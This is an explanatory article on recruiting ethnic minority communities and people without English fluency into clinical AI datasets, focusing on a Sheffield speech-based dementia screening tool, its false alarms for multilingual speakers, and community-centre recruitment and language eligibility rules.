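# Recruiting ethnic minority communities, and people who lack the test language, into clinical AI datasets

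## What a clinical AI dataset must represent, and who is usually missing

A clinical AI dataset is a collection of patient records, such as scans, blood results or voice recordings, each with a diagnosis. Developers use it to build and test software for medical decisions. An algorithm searches the records for patterns that go with each diagnosis, and the finished tool applies those patterns to new patients. Its accuracy for a patient depends partly on whether the dataset included similar people. Dementia studies often enrol few people from ethnic minorities, and many exclude people who do not speak the language of the test, or whose memory has declined too far for them to finish it or to consent.

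Suppose a woman in her seventies, who moved to Sheffield from Somalia in middle age, has started to forget appointments. Her GP refers her to a memory clinic, where she first takes a screening test on a laptop that plays questions in English and analyses her spoken answers. She pauses, hunts for words and keeps her sentences short. *False positive bias in AI-powered speech-based cognitive screening for multilingual English speakers* (Pahar, Illingworth and colleagues, 2026) lists a smaller vocabulary, simpler language and longer pauses among the early signs of cognitive decline in speech. A healthy person speaking a language she learned late may show all of these. Software can distinguish decline from the effects of learning a language late only if its developers gave it recordings of people like her, with and without dementia.

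### How a speech-based screening tool works

CognoMemory, formerly CognoSpeak, is a tool of this kind, and so far researchers have mainly used it to collect recordings. A team at the University of Sheffield developed it with the city's teaching hospitals and a software company, Therapy Box. Participants open it in a web browser at home, in a clinic or in a community centre, and choose one of four on-screen virtual interviewers of different ages and ethnicities. The interviewer gives 14 prompts in a fixed order. The first prompts ask about motivation, how participants view their own memory, and how much it worries them. Five prompts then test recall, for instance by asking what has been in the news or which school they went to, and one concerns cognitive functioning. In two fluency tasks, participants name as many animals, and as many words beginning with P, as they can in a minute. Finally,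 they describe two pictures and read a passage aloud.

*CognoSpeak* (Pahar, Tao and colleagues, 2025) describes how to turn such recordings into a classifier, the program that assigns a diagnosis. Speech recognition software transcribes the audio, and other software converts each recording into numbers called features. Acoustic features measure the sound of the voice, and linguistic features measure the words. One common linguistic feature, TF-IDF, gives a word a high weight when a speaker uses it often and few other speakers use it at all.

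Each participant also needs a reference diagnosis, which the developers treat as correct. For patients from National Health Service (NHS) memory clinics, clinicians make this diagnosis using the patient's history, cognitive tests, blood tests and brain scans. Volunteers who sign up online mostly report their own diagnosis. The developers then adjust the classifier until its outputs match the reference diagnoses as closely as possible. The classifier labels each new recording as healthy, mild cognitive impairment (MCI) or dementia. MCI is a measurable decline in memory or thinking that does not yet prevent independent living, and "cognitively impaired" covers both MCI and dementia.

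### False alarms and missed cases

If the woman from Somalia is healthy but the tool labels her impaired, she faces needless investigations and worry. The false positive rate is the share of healthy people whom a test wrongly labels impaired. If she has dementia but the tool labels her healthy, she may go home without the help she needs. Sensitivity is the share of impaired people whom a test correctly detects; the rest are missed.

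Pahar, Illingworth and colleagues (2026) released recordings from 400 CognoMemory participants as *PROCESS-2*. They tested a classifier on manual transcripts of the animal-naming task from ten people with dementia, 30 with MCI and 40 who were healthy. Of the ten people with dementia, it labelled six as having dementia, three as having MCI and one as healthy. A clinic that followed up everyone labelled with dementia or MCI would catch nine of the ten, a sensitivity of 90%. The classifier also gave one of those two labels to 23 of the 30 people with MCI, so sensitivity for all impaired people was 32 out of 40, or 80%. It labelled 30 of the healthy people correctly, eight as having MCI and two as having dementia, so the false positive rate was 10 out of 40, or 25%.

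Sensitivity is calculated from only the impaired people in that example, and the false positive rate from only the healthy ones. A study that records a thousand healthy Somali speakers and no impaired ones can therefore estimate the false positive rate among Somali speakers precisely, but it can't estimate sensitivity for them.

### Three things that "representative" can mean

A dataset is representative to the extent that the people in it resemble the people on whom the tool will be used, in the ways that affect the tool's errors. For a speech test, first language, age, schooling and severity of illness plausibly matter, while handedness probably does not. Generalisability, by contrast, is whether a tool's measured accuracy holds for people and places outside its dataset. A tool might generalise from an unrepresentative dataset by luck, but nobody could know that without testing it on the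 people the dataset left out.

Researchers use "representative" loosely. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) reviewed 140 papers that introduced new datasets at two AI conferences and found a dozen that claimed to be representative without justification. Where the term had a definite meaning, two meanings recurred. In one, every group has the same share of the sample as it has of the population. In the other, which Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard call Noah's Ark, the sample must include every relevant group, whatever its share. The two conflict because a sample that boosts small groups to cover them no longer has the population's averages.

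The third requirement is that the dataset include enough people in each group, both healthy and impaired, to measure the tool's errors in that group. Coverage alone is not enough, because one Somali speaker with dementia would satisfy it, and you can't calculate an error rate from one person. The health-data experts consulted for *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) treat a sample that is too small as a source of inaccuracy in its own right, alongside a skewed one.

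Even very large studies can include few dementia cases from minority groups. *Population-specific dementia risk prediction using deep transfer learning in diverse populations* covers 490,031 members of UK Biobank, a long-running British health study. Of these, 7,745 White participants developed dementia, compared with 152 Asian and 133 Black participants. If a test caught 80% of cases in each group, the margin of error on that figure would be under one percentage point for the White participants and about seven points for the Black participants. If a group had only ten cases and the test caught eight, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 49% to 94%.

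CognoMemory shows that a dataset can roughly match a population's ethnic mix and still lack language diversity among people with the condition. South Asian people make up 6.9% of the UK population and Black people 4.0%, according to *South Asian, Black and White ethnicity and the effect of potentially modifiable risk factors for dementia*. In the Sheffield study of false positives, 101 of 1,395 participants (7.2%) were South Asian and 54 (3.9%) were Somali. These shares are close to the national ones, although Somali speakers are only part of the UK's Black population. Yet all 206 participants with MCI or dementia spoke only English. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard suggest measuring coverage by entropy, which rises as people spread more evenly over the categories. For language background among the impaired participants, it is zero, the lowest possible value.

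The gap is easy to overlook because researchers usually report ethnicity and diagnosis in separate table columns. Both columns can look well filled when the dataset has no impaired Somali speakers. The same gap appeared earlier in the project. By January 2025, about one in eight of more than 1,600 participants came from an ethnic minority. But among the 126 whose recordings Pahar and colleagues analysed for the *CognoSpeak* paper, 53 of the 63 impaired people were White, and the other ten, all with MCI, had not stated their ethnicity. Outside researchers who download *PROCESS-2* cannot check for this gap, because its participant table gives age and gender but not ethnicity.

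After finding that healthy multilingual speakers drew false alarms about two and a half times as often as monolingual ones, the team excluded all multilingual participants from the data for a later study, *Improved automatic speech-based cognitive assessment using neuropsychologically calibrated diagnostic labels* (Pahar, Illingworth and colleagues, 2026), on the ground that current systems are not yet reliable enough for their speech. That choice is defensible because the experiment was about something else, but it means that the improved accuracy they report applies to monolingual English speakers.

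### Who is missing from dementia research

The best recent count comes from clinical trials, which, unlike the Sheffield community recruitment, mostly enrol people who already have a diagnosis. *Racial and Ethnic Representation in Dementia Clinical Trials Registered on ClinicalTrials.gov* (Kramarczyk, Ballard and colleagues, 2026) covers 163 phase II to IV dementia trials from the main US trial register that had ended, posted results and recruited only in the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada. It excludes 145 trials that also recruited elsewhere. Only 96 of the 163 reported ethnicity. Of their 12,900 participant records, 80.6% were for White people, 6.1% for Black people, 4.0% for Asian people and 2.2% for Hispanic people.

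Kramarczyk and colleagues also compared trials from 2000 to 2015 with trials from 2016 to 2019. Reporting improved greatly, and every trial in the later period gave ethnicity. But the Asian share fell from 4.9% to 1.2% and the Hispanic share from 2.2% to 0.7%, while the Black share stayed near 6%. They interpreted this as a decline in diversity, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because the share of participants in the "unknown or other" category rose from 3.2% to 10.4%. If about half of that increase consisted of Asian participants, it would account for the fall in the Asian share. The data show more clearly that trials remained overwhelmingly White. The figures are little guide to Britain in particular, since 83 of the 96 trials ran only in the United States.

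The population with dementia is also expected to become more ethnically diverse. People from minority ethnic groups made up 5% of Britons aged 60 and over in 2021 and will make up 27% by 2050, according to projections in *Living well with dementia*, which also projects that the number of minority ethnic people with dementia will rise from 26,000 to 400,000. *Ethnic variations in referrals to the Leicester memory and dementia assessment service* gives a much lower forecast, from 25,000 to 172,000 by 2051, which is still a sevenfold rise compared with a doubling in the whole population. The two forecasts are too far apart for either number to be very reliable, but both predict an increase. *Key factors influencing post-diagnostic support and care planning for people with dementia* attributes the rise to the ageing of migrant generations, more dementia at younger ages and more risk factors for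 vascular dementia. CTV News reported a similar projection for Canada, with people of Asian origin going from 8% of dementia cases in 2020 to 24% in 2050.

A screening tool trained now would therefore be used on more and more patients of the kind its dataset lacks. *Research on dementia and inequalities in care and support* brings together British evidence that people from some minority ethnic groups are also diagnosed later in the illness, with more severe symptoms. By then, presumably, fewer of them can manage a 14-part test in a second language, so a research team that recruits at clinics will find few who qualify.

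### Four reasons a person may be absent

A woman from Somalia could be missing from a dataset because nobody invited her, she could not do the test, she could not consent, or she did not want to take part. The dataset does not show which reason applies, but each calls for a different remedy.

Most invitations come through clinics and volunteer registries. Chan, Glover and colleagues (2026) reviewed American research centres in *Outreach, Recruitment and Engagement Cores of NIA-designated Alzheimer's Disease Research Centers* and found that doctors refer fewer people from under-studied groups to dementia studies. This is partly because people in these groups less often tell a doctor about memory problems and are less often diagnosed when they are impaired.

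When people cannot do the test, the reason is usually language. *PROCESS-2* excluded people whose English was too weak for the assessment, and many American studies have similar rules, although fewer than half of older immigrants in the United States speak English very well. Severe speech or movement problems can also rule a person out. *PROCESS-2* required everyone to have the legal capacity to consent, which means being able to understand, retain and weigh information about a study and to communicate a decision. This rule excludes almost only impaired people, and the most impaired first, although a team needs these people to measure sensitivity.

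Of the explanations for why groups are missing, unwillingness is the easiest for researchers to overuse. Some people do distrust research, because of past abuses and their own treatment by health services. Taking part can also be a burden, and at one Michigan centre Black participants reported a heavier burden than White participants did. But Chan and colleagues also report that people from under-studied groups are willing to join dementia research and want to hear more about it. A team that has not invited people, or has offered only an English test, cannot conclude that they refused.

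CognoMemory has no completed assessments from multilingual people with cognitive impairment, and more than one reason may explain this. Pahar and colleagues write in their account of data collection that every such participant lacked the English to complete the assessment, but in their limitations they write that the community centres had no patients. Their eligibility rules for the centres also barred anyone with a diagnosed neurodegenerative condition, which would have excluded most people with known dementia even if they had come and spoken fluent English. If language was the main obstacle, a Somali version of the test might fill the gap. If the centres had no patients, the team also needs to recruit through clinics, and if the eligibility rule was the main cause, the team could change it. Alderman and colleagues' guidelines recommend that dataset builders name the groups they know to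 be missing and explain why, but Pahar and colleagues do not settle why this group is missing, though they name it clearly.

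## Recruiting through ethnic minority community centres

Community centres can reach people whom no clinic or registry has invited. The Sheffield team recruited through four of them, and its work suggests that others could follow these steps in order: set a target for each group, choose partner centres, fund them, train people from the community as recruiters, hold workshops, run the assessments on site, and report the results back. Early choices limit later ones. For example, even excellent recruiters will not find many seventy-year-olds at a centre where most members are under fifty.

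### Setting a target for each group

A sample of 1,000 people that matched Britain's ethnic mix would include about 69 South Asian and 40 Black people, and only a fraction of them would have dementia. A team that wants to measure errors in every group therefore does better to recruit equal numbers from each.

AI-READI is an American dataset for research on type 2 diabetes. *Cross-sectional design and protocol for Artificial Intelligence Ready and Equitable Atlas* (Owsley, Matthies and colleagues, 2025) describes a target of 4,000 people aged 40 and over from Birmingham (Alabama), San Diego and Seattle. The researchers planned to recruit equal numbers of Asian, Black, Hispanic and White participants, equal numbers of men and women, and equal numbers at each of four stages from no diabetes to insulin treatment. This makes 32 groups of 125 people.

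The November 2024 release had 1,067 participants. AI-READI (2024) lists 305 White (29%), 291 Black (27%), 247 Asian (23%) and 224 Hispanic (21%) people. A sample of the same size with the ethnic mix of the US population would have included only about 146 Black and 68 Asian people. Disease stage was harder to balance than ethnicity, since only 140 participants (13%) were on insulin, against a target of 25%.

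Recruiting equal numbers from each group distorts any average across the whole dataset. Suppose a tool wrongly flags 13% of healthy people in a majority group and 33% in a minority group that makes up a tenth of patients. The overall false positive rate would be 23% in a test with equal numbers from both groups, but 15% in the clinic. Researchers can correct this by weighting each group's rate by its share of patients. They can't make this correction if a proportional sample contains too few people from the minority group to calculate its rate.

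Even with 1,067 participants, AI-READI reserves only 40 people from each ethnic group for testing models, or about ten per group at each stage of diabetes. As the earlier dementia example showed, ten cases are too few to estimate sensitivity precisely.

AI-READI's recruiters came this close to ethnic balance without using community centres. They searched the health records of three health systems for eligible patients and wrote to them in waves, first by letter and then by email. After each wave, they checked who had joined and could write to more people from underrepresented groups. This method only reaches people who already have a health record, and the study required everyone to speak, read and understand English. Owsley and colleagues also warn that volunteers may differ from people who don't respond. We can therefore learn little from their success about how to reach the woman from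 Somalia.

The project has since loosened its ethnic target. Matthies, Edberg and colleagues (2026), in *A Manual of Procedures*, still aim for equal numbers by disease stage and sex but only "encourage" the enrolment of several races and ethnicities. The E in the project's name has changed from "Equitable" to "Exploratory". The loosening may not be complete, because UC San Diego's *AI Ready and Exploratory Atlas for Diabetes Insights*, a trial listing under the new name, still gives the goal as a cohort balanced by race and ethnicity.

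Outside researchers also benefit less from the balanced recruitment than they might expect. By December 2025 the dataset had grown to 2,280 people, according to FAIR Data Innovations Hub's *Version 3 of the AI-READI Dataset is Released* (2025), but the public version leaves out sex, race and ethnicity. *SSM-CGM* (2025), a glucose forecasting study that used the data, attributes this to the risk of re-identifying participants and stigmatising them. Someone who tests a model on the public version therefore can't break down its score by ethnic group. A team should decide early who will have access to the ethnicity data, and on what terms, or only the team will benefit from its careful recruitment.

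The Sheffield team also aimed for equal numbers, with 50 people at each centre. If 30% of 50 healthy people receive false alarms, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way. Halving that margin takes 200 people, because it shrinks with the square root of the sample size. Fifty people per centre were enough to show a large gap between multilingual and monolingual speakers once the team pooled the four groups, but too few to rank the groups.

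The more serious weakness is that the Sheffield team set a target for the number of participants but not for how many should have MCI or dementia. AI-READI's plan had a quota for each stage of disease within each ethnic group. If the Sheffield team had set a quota of, say, 25 Somali speakers with MCI or dementia, it would have known within months that it could not recruit that many through the centre.

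### Choosing the centres, funding them and training champions

The team began with the Israac Somali Community Association in Sheffield and later added Chinese and South Asian groups, according to the University of Sheffield's *Sheffield researchers win global Made with Patients award for dementia tool collaboration*. Pahar and colleagues included South Asian centres in two cities because people in Bradford speak English with a West Yorkshire accent and people in Sheffield with a South Yorkshire one, and they wanted to see whether the tool treated the two differently. Bradford is also an obvious place to look, since 31% of its residents are South Asian, compared with 7% in Sheffield. Their analysis includes 202 people from the four centres:

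| Centre | City | Languages alongside English | Participants | Mean age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israac Somali Community Association | Sheffield | Somali | 54 | 41 |
| Sheffield Chinese Community Centre | Sheffield | Mandarin, Cantonese | 47 | 56 |
| ShipShape Community Hub | Sheffield | Hindi, Urdu, Punjabi, Mirpuri, Arabic | 50 | 52 |
| Meri Yaadain | Bradford | Hindi, Urdu, Punjabi, Mirpuri, Arabic | 51 | 54 |

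Money for this work came from a patient and public involvement grant from the National Institute for Health and Care Research (NIHR), Britain's main public funder of health research outside the laboratory. Braun, Illingworth and colleagues (2025), in *Improving diversity and research inclusion in trials*, say the grant made recruitment through the centres possible, but they do not give its size or say how much each centre received. Another team would want both figures when drawing up a budget, which would need to cover staff time, rooms, training and, judging by the experience in Sheffield, a decent internet connection.

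The grant supported research champions, who are community members trained to explain the study to others, recruit for it and help participants take part. Devices for Dignity, an NIHR research centre for health technology that worked on the project, recruited champions from each community and supported them with training in research methods and Good Clinical Practice, the international standard for running studies on people. Muse Jama, who works at Israac, became a community research associate on the project.

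Champions who help with cognitive tests need practice in giving them as well as a course on research rules. AI-READI set a useful standard by requiring each coordinator to carry out every part of the protocol correctly on at least three practice volunteers before testing any participant.

Champions and researchers also held workshops and meetings, where people discussed the taboo around dementia and their beliefs about research, technology and AI. As a result, participants can now choose their on-screen interviewer, a change that Heidi Christensen, who leads the speech technology work at Sheffield, credits to the Somali centre. The change is modest, but making it after recording everyone with a single interviewer would have introduced a difference between early and late recordings.

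### Running assessments and returning results

Participants took the test either at home or at their centre, where a champion could help them. They also completed pen-and-paper tests to give the team a measure of their cognition independent of the software. Unreliable internet connections in both settings stopped some people from finishing. In communal rooms, the microphone often picked up background noise and sometimes the helper's voice. A model might learn to associate these sounds with a diagnosis.

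A short pilot would expose most of these problems. Each of AI-READI's three sites planned to try the protocol on ten volunteers and adjust it before starting full recruitment. At a community centre, ten trial recordings would be enough to show whether the hall is too loud or the wifi too weak, and the team could then book a side room or bring its own connection. Helpers could also note when they spoke, so that researchers can cut those passages later.

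The last step is to tell the community what the study found. With Israac, the Sheffield partners made a film about the project's progress and how researchers and community members built their relationship. Teams should report unwelcome findings too. The tool wrongly labelled about a third of the healthy people from these centres as impaired, and participants deserve to hear that before a clinic offers them the test. Sending each participant the software's result would have been a mistake, since it would have frightened 67 healthy people out of 202. Before the first session, teams should also agree with a local memory clinic what to do when someone scores poorly on the pen-and-paper test.

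### What each recruitment route yielded

Braun and colleagues compare three recruitment routes. Online sign-up supplied over half of all participants, but the proportion of participants from ethnic minorities who came that way was under 5%. Ethnic minority patients from GP practices and hospitals added another 1%. The community centres had recruited 152 people when Braun and colleagues reported, 9% of all participants and 35.4% of those from ethnic minorities.

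Either one of these percentages is wrong, or at least 175 ethnic minority participants, a tenth of the whole study, joined by a route that Braun and colleagues do not describe. If 152 people are 9% of the total, the study had about 1,690 participants. If the same 152 are 35.4% of the ethnic minority participants, there were about 430 of those, or a quarter of the total. But the three routes described account for less than 15% of the total (under 5%, plus 1%, plus 9%).

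The team's January 2025 count suggests an error. One in eight of its participants, or roughly 200 people, then came from an ethnic minority, which is close to the total from the three routes. On that count, the centres supplied about three quarters of ethnic minority participants instead of about a third. A difference in definitions could also explain the mismatch. Some British researchers count everyone who is not White British as an ethnic minority, including White people from other countries, who could sign up online without appearing in a count of Black and Asian recruits. On either reading, the four centres brought in more people from ethnic minorities than the website and clinics combined.

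The clinics' tiny contribution is the most worrying figure, because clinics are where people with dementia are. The problem goes beyond this project. In *Four decades of under-representation*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) report figures for 524 people enrolled in research at an NHS trust in Wolverhampton. White people made up 76.5% of them but 60.5% of the local population. Asian people made up 11.6%, against 21.1% locally, and Black people 4.8%, against 9.3%.

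The comparison between routes is still rough. Braun and colleagues do not report how many people each route invited, or how much money and staff time each recruit took. The centres also benefited from a campaign aimed at ethnic minorities, whereas the website was open to everyone. An online campaign in Somali or Urdu, with someone to phone for help, might have done much better.

### Whom the centres bring in, and whom they miss

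The participants with dementia in the Sheffield study had a mean age of 71. The Somali participants had a mean age of 41, and all four centre groups had a mean age below 60. The team had planned to recruit only people over 50, to match the patients whom GPs send to memory clinics. It dropped the age limit because some centres had a young membership and many of the older members spoke too little English for the test.

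People who came to Britain as children, or who use English at work, tend to speak it more fluently than their parents. If a speech test gives false alarms to a third of a fairly young group, it could well do worse with their healthy parents, although age and fluency may not fully explain the false alarms. The study can't show whether it does, because the older people with the least English never completed the test.

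All 202 were also healthy. The eligibility rules partly explain this, but the setting probably contributed. Someone who gets lost on the way, or who feels ashamed of forgetting names, may stop going to a community centre long before a diagnosis. Champions who recruit from the people at the centre will miss those who have stopped going.

The type of venue can also affect which members of a community join. In Chao's 2011 study of 125 Chinese Americans, men made up 73% of those who joined at community health fairs but only 41% of those who joined at an outreach clinic. *Examining the Role of Community Engagement in Enhancing the Participation* (Dabiri, Raman and colleagues, 2024) includes these figures in its review of recruitment for Alzheimer's research. A team that relies on one kind of venue may therefore correct an ethnic imbalance but introduce an imbalance of sex or age.

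Younger members could help researchers reach people who stay at home. Kumar and colleagues interviewed 22 South Asian and Black adults aged 19 to 30 in England about research and their families. Kumar and colleagues suggest that researchers approach parents and grandparents through young adults, who often interpret for older relatives and explain official letters to them. The idea is plausible, but nobody in the study recruited a relative, and only two of the interviewees were Black. For a dementia dataset, the simplest approach would be for the champion to ask each healthy recruit whether anyone in the family has memory problems and, if so, offer a home visit.

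### Whether community recruitment works better than other routes

Reviewers recommend community engagement far more often than anyone tests it. Dabiri and colleagues found 49 studies of Alzheimer's disease and related dementias that had recruited ethnic minority participants through community contacts such as churches, local clinics and advisory boards. Only about half reported whether they had evaluated their approach, and the evaluation methods varied widely. Thirty-nine of the 49 used several approaches, so even when recruitment went well, it was unclear which one had worked. Dabiri and colleagues judge the evidence limited.

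Reviews from across medicine provide little evidence on whether community engagement improves recruitment. Owusu-Addo, Bennor and colleagues (2024), in *Recruitment, retention and reporting of variables related to ethnic diversity*, examined 62 systematic reviews of ethnic diversity in trials, of which 14 discussed recruitment. These reviews most often named community engagement as the predominant strategy. But only two of the reviews had any data on whether a strategy was effective, and neither had such data on community engagement. One found more ethnic minority participants in weight-loss trials that used smartphones, and the other found no benefit from clinical referral or advertising. Owusu-Addo and colleagues also gave 57 of the 62 reviews their lowest confidence rating.

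British reviews give similar advice. *Barriers and facilitators for engaging underrepresented ethnic minority populations in healthcare research* (Pardhan, Sehmbi and colleagues, 2025) combined 11 reviews by UK-based authors. The main barriers were mistrust, cost and practical difficulties, language, and not knowing about the research. Its recommendations include community engagement and education workshops. The paper is good evidence of what puts people off, but weaker evidence of how many more would join if a team followed the advice.

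*Diversity in United States Dementia Prevention Trials* (Lazaar, Van Beek and colleagues, 2025) offers the closest thing to a measurement. It collected 44 trials of measures such as exercise and supplements in people with normal cognition, and compared the percentage of non-Latino White participants in trials that used a given recruitment route with the percentage in trials that did not. Only 24 trials had the data for this.

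| Route | Trials using it | Median White share, route used | Median White share, route not used | Estimated difference in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Church | 4 | 74.7% | 89.9% | 13.1 (−4.1 to 21.4) |
| Referral and word of mouth | 6 | 77.8% | 89.9% | 12.0 (−1.0 to 22.7) |
| Television and radio | 6 | 78.7% | 92.3% | 10.0 (−2.4 to 20.4) |
| Newspaper | 9 | 81.4% | 91.7% | 6.8 (−4.1 to 16.7) |
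| Mailings | 11 | 92.9% | 82.5% | −5.3 (−16.2 to 3.5) |

To estimate each difference, Lazaar and colleagues paired every trial that used the route with every trial that did not, calculated the difference in White share for each pair, and took the median. A positive number means that trials using the route were more diverse. The estimates are highest for church and word of mouth and lowest for mailings, as advocates of community recruitment would predict, but every interval includes zero, so the data are also compatible with no difference.

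Even a clear difference would not show that the recruitment route caused it, because a team that goes to churches or asks friends of friends has often already decided to seek out a particular community. One of the trials tested Latin dancing, enrolled only Latino participants and found some of them through the lead investigator's personal connections. Such a trial makes word of mouth appear to increase diversity, even though the team had decided whom to enrol before recruitment began. Lazaar and colleagues call their comparisons exploratory and note that no trial reported how many people each of its routes had enrolled.

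None of these reviews identifies a study that assigned recruitment routes at random, which would be needed to separate the effect of the route from the aims of the team that chose it. Such a study looks feasible. Researchers could randomly assign six of twelve community centres to start with a trained champion and the other six to start with only leaflets and a web link. After six months they would record how many members of each centre had joined, how old they were and how many had memory problems, and then provide champions to the other six. Until then, the Sheffield numbers are reasonable grounds for trying community centres, but they can't show how much the champions added to what a poster and a phone number would have achieved.

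### Who does the work and who gains

This kind of recruitment is a lot of work for small organisations. Their staff learn research rules, explain the study, find participants, lend rooms and sit with people during the test, while a university and a software company gain recordings, publications and perhaps a product. If the centres are not paid for this work, the people whom medical research has served worst are subsidising it.

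Paying the centres is the obvious response, and the Sheffield team had a grant for involving the public. The team also shared some of the credit. Braun and colleagues' study has 13 authors, nine of whom work at the four centres, and Israac shared an international award for patient involvement with the researchers. However, none of the seven authors on Pahar and colleagues' paper about false alarms lists an affiliation with a centre, and the acknowledgements include NHS clinicians and the software company but not the centres.

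Funding for a single project is also not enough. Lazaar and colleagues point out that funders impose heavy paperwork on community partners and seldom pay for lasting partnerships. They recommend lighter documentation and funding that begins before a trial and continues after it. A centre that trains champions for one study and then loses its funding has to start again for the next, and its members may reasonably conclude that the researchers wanted only their data.

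Defenders of such projects also argue that the communities gain a tool that works for them. That is a fair reason to take part, since a tool built without their recordings would probably work less well for them. The Sheffield communities do not yet have such a tool. The team showed that its tool misjudges these speakers, then left them out of the data for its improved model. Centres could ask for a written commitment before agreeing to recruit, for instance that the developers will not sell the tool for use with the centre's members until it meets a stated false positive rate and sensitivity in their language group.

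How a team pays also affects who takes part. Lazaar and colleagues report that paying participants can improve diversity but has raised ethical concerns, presumably because poorer people may find the money hard to refuse. Modest payments are still common. Kumar and colleagues gave each interviewee a £50 voucher for up to an hour's conversation, and AI-READI pays participants once they have returned their monitoring devices. Paying centres a fee per recruit would be the wrong choice, because it would reward them for finding the people who are easiest to record, who are young, healthy and fluent in English. An older person with memory problems might need three visits and an interpreter. Paying for staff hours removes that incentive and lets a champion spend an afternoon with a family whose grandmother may then decide not to take part.

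## Deciding whether to require the test language

A language requirement can exclude people who are willing to take part. Some requirements are necessary for the test to work, while others only save researchers the work of offering another language. A team should decide which kind it has before recruitment starts, because adding a language later means new prompts, new tests and another round of recruiting.

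### How often studies require English

Mitchell, Ehrenkranz and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of eligibility criteria in Alzheimer's and related dementias clinical trials*, read the entry rules of 196 trials funded by the US National Institute on Aging. They found a language rule in 93 (47%), and 42% of all the trials accepted only English speakers. They then checked the grant applications of the trials that listed no language rule and found one for another 42 trials, bringing the total to 135 (69%). Published criteria can therefore greatly understate how common language rules are.

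An older and much larger count probably has the same weakness. Muthukumar, Morrell and Bierer (2021), in *Evaluating the frequency of English language requirements in clinical trial eligibility criteria*, searched the US register for trials of every kind that started in 2019 or 2020. Of 14,367 trials, 19% required English, 2.7% offered translation and 78% did not mention language. Among the 366 trials that had posted a full protocol, 37% required English.

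Emergency medicine has newer figures. *Narrative Review of Emergency Medicine Clinical Research Examining Exclusion by Language* (Curt, Kahn-Boesel and colleagues, 2025) found that 163 of 281 American studies (58%) excluded patients who preferred a language other than English. Among the studies of health equity, 47% did so. In Britain, *English language ability as an exclusion criterion in emergency research* (Sherman, Tabner and Johnson, 2026) found that 23 of 129 studies with a site in the East Midlands (18%) excluded patients for this reason. The real gap between the countries is smaller, because the American review counted only studies that mentioned language, while the British one counted every study.

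Sherman and colleagues also tried to find out how many people the rules excluded. They set aside eight of the 23 studies, for instance because relatives or interpreters could help, and looked for screening records from the other 15. Only five had any. In those five, recruiters excluded between 2% (41 of 1,903 people) and 7% (35 of 470) for language or communication. By comparison, 1.9% of people in the region speak English poorly or not at all. Recruiters recorded deafness and speech problems under the same heading as poor English, and the records omit people they never approached.

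Removing a language requirement from a protocol does not by itself recruit the people it excluded. *Language-related eligibility criteria in UK randomised trials* (Isaacs, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) covers 32 British trials for depression and type 2 diabetes, half of which stated a language requirement. The depression trials without one were, if anything, less diverse, with a median of 2.8% non-White participants against 5.7% in those with one. Only one of the 32 trials mentioned translation or interpreting, and without either, a requirement to give informed consent can exclude the same people. All 32 trials date from before November 2024, when the NIHR made plans for inclusion a condition of funding, so newer British studies may be more inclusive.

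Public consultations about health AI have also been held in English only. Ryan, Sielaff and colleagues (*Community perspectives on health AI*, 2026) describe discussions with 159 people in Michigan, all of whom had to be fluent in English, although a community centre for Arab Americans helped to recruit them. In Australia, Frost, Aquino and colleagues (*Understanding Public Judgements on Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, 2025) excluded people who needed an interpreter, because the team could not provide interpreters for several languages while keeping the conversation natural. Marchant, Hossain and colleagues (*A multiperspective investigation of the underrepresentation of minoritized ethnic participants*, 2025) asked 13 Black and South Asian people in Britain what keeps their communities out of dementia research. They too required fluent English, and participants named language as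 one of the barriers. Developers who rely on consultations like these have not heard from the people an English-only tool would affect most.

### Testing the reasons for the rule

Cost was the most common answer when Sherman and colleagues asked 31 research staff why studies have language rules. Ten of the 12 who had worked on emergency studies chose it. But excluding people may not save money overall. Sherman and colleagues had run a trial of salbutamol, an asthma drug, for the pain of kidney stones, and had excluded people who could not communicate in English, partly because they had no money for translation. They later calculated that these patients could have made up to 16% of participants if everyone eligible had agreed to take part. The trial recruited so slowly that it needed a funded extension.

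A small team cannot offer every language. Members of the four Sheffield and Bradford centres together speak at least eight languages besides English. Curt and colleagues propose offering at least one extra language, chosen to suit the hospital's population. A tight budget can justify offering only one extra language, but it is a weak reason to offer none.

Researchers have a better case for requiring the test language when no valid version of the test exists in another language. Muthukumar and colleagues reject cost as a scientific justification but accept the lack of a valid version, at least where translating and validating a test would delay the research. This justification applies to CognoMemory, whose spoken prompts and word-based features are in English. It does not apply to every cognitive test, since the standard American dementia test battery has a Spanish version designed to be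 equivalent, according to *Feasibility and Cultural Adaptation of a Community-Engaged Physical Activity Intervention*.

An English-only rule also doesn't ensure that test scores are valid, because many of the people who meet it speak English as a second language. *The Canadian multi‐ethnic research on aging (CAMERA) study* (Marawi, Rai and colleagues, 2026) tested everyone in English. Its South Asian and Chinese participants scored about two points lower on the 30-point Montreal Cognitive Assessment (MoCA) than White participants with similar schooling, and the gap was widest on items that depend on English and Western culture.

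A different reason to require the test language is to keep results comparable. *Effects of a Patient-Provider, Collaborative, Medication-Planning Tool*, a diabetes trial, enrolled only native English speakers, to limit anything that might weaken the treatment's effect or confuse the findings. That is reasonable for a first test of whether a treatment works at all. But clinics will use a screening tool on patients with all of that variation, so a team that removes it from the dataset learns less about how the tool will perform.

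Mixing languages in a dataset can mislead an AI model. If most Somali recordings came from people with dementia and most English ones from healthy people, the model could learn to treat Somali speech as a sign of dementia. Somali speech would then be a shortcut, a feature that predicts the diagnosis in the dataset but not in the clinic. Recruiting both healthy and impaired people in each language guards against this. Excluding Somali speakers also prevents the shortcut, but leaves the tool's performance on them unknown.

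Safety is the strongest reason to require the test language in drug trials, where someone who cannot describe a side effect may come to harm, and in emergencies, where waiting for an interpreter may delay treatment. Recording someone describing a picture carries little physical risk. The more likely harms are that she does not understand what she has agreed to, or that a wrong result frightens her. A good explanation in her own language would reduce both.

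An English-only rule is sound when the study measures performance in English, no valid alternative exists, and the team claims accuracy only for people who could have met the rule. If an interpreter could be present without changing the measurement, the rule only saves work. AI-READI, the American diabetes dataset, required English, yet its retinal photographs and glucose readings would have been just as good if the participant spoke only Spanish. Its questionnaires and cognitive test would have needed Spanish versions. In *Digital Health Tool for Preventing Blindness From Diabetic Retinopathy*, the protocol for another diabetes project, the researchers explain that they required fluent English to design their first prototype efficiently, and promise that later versions will take account of other speakers. By then, English speakers may already have determined what the tool does.

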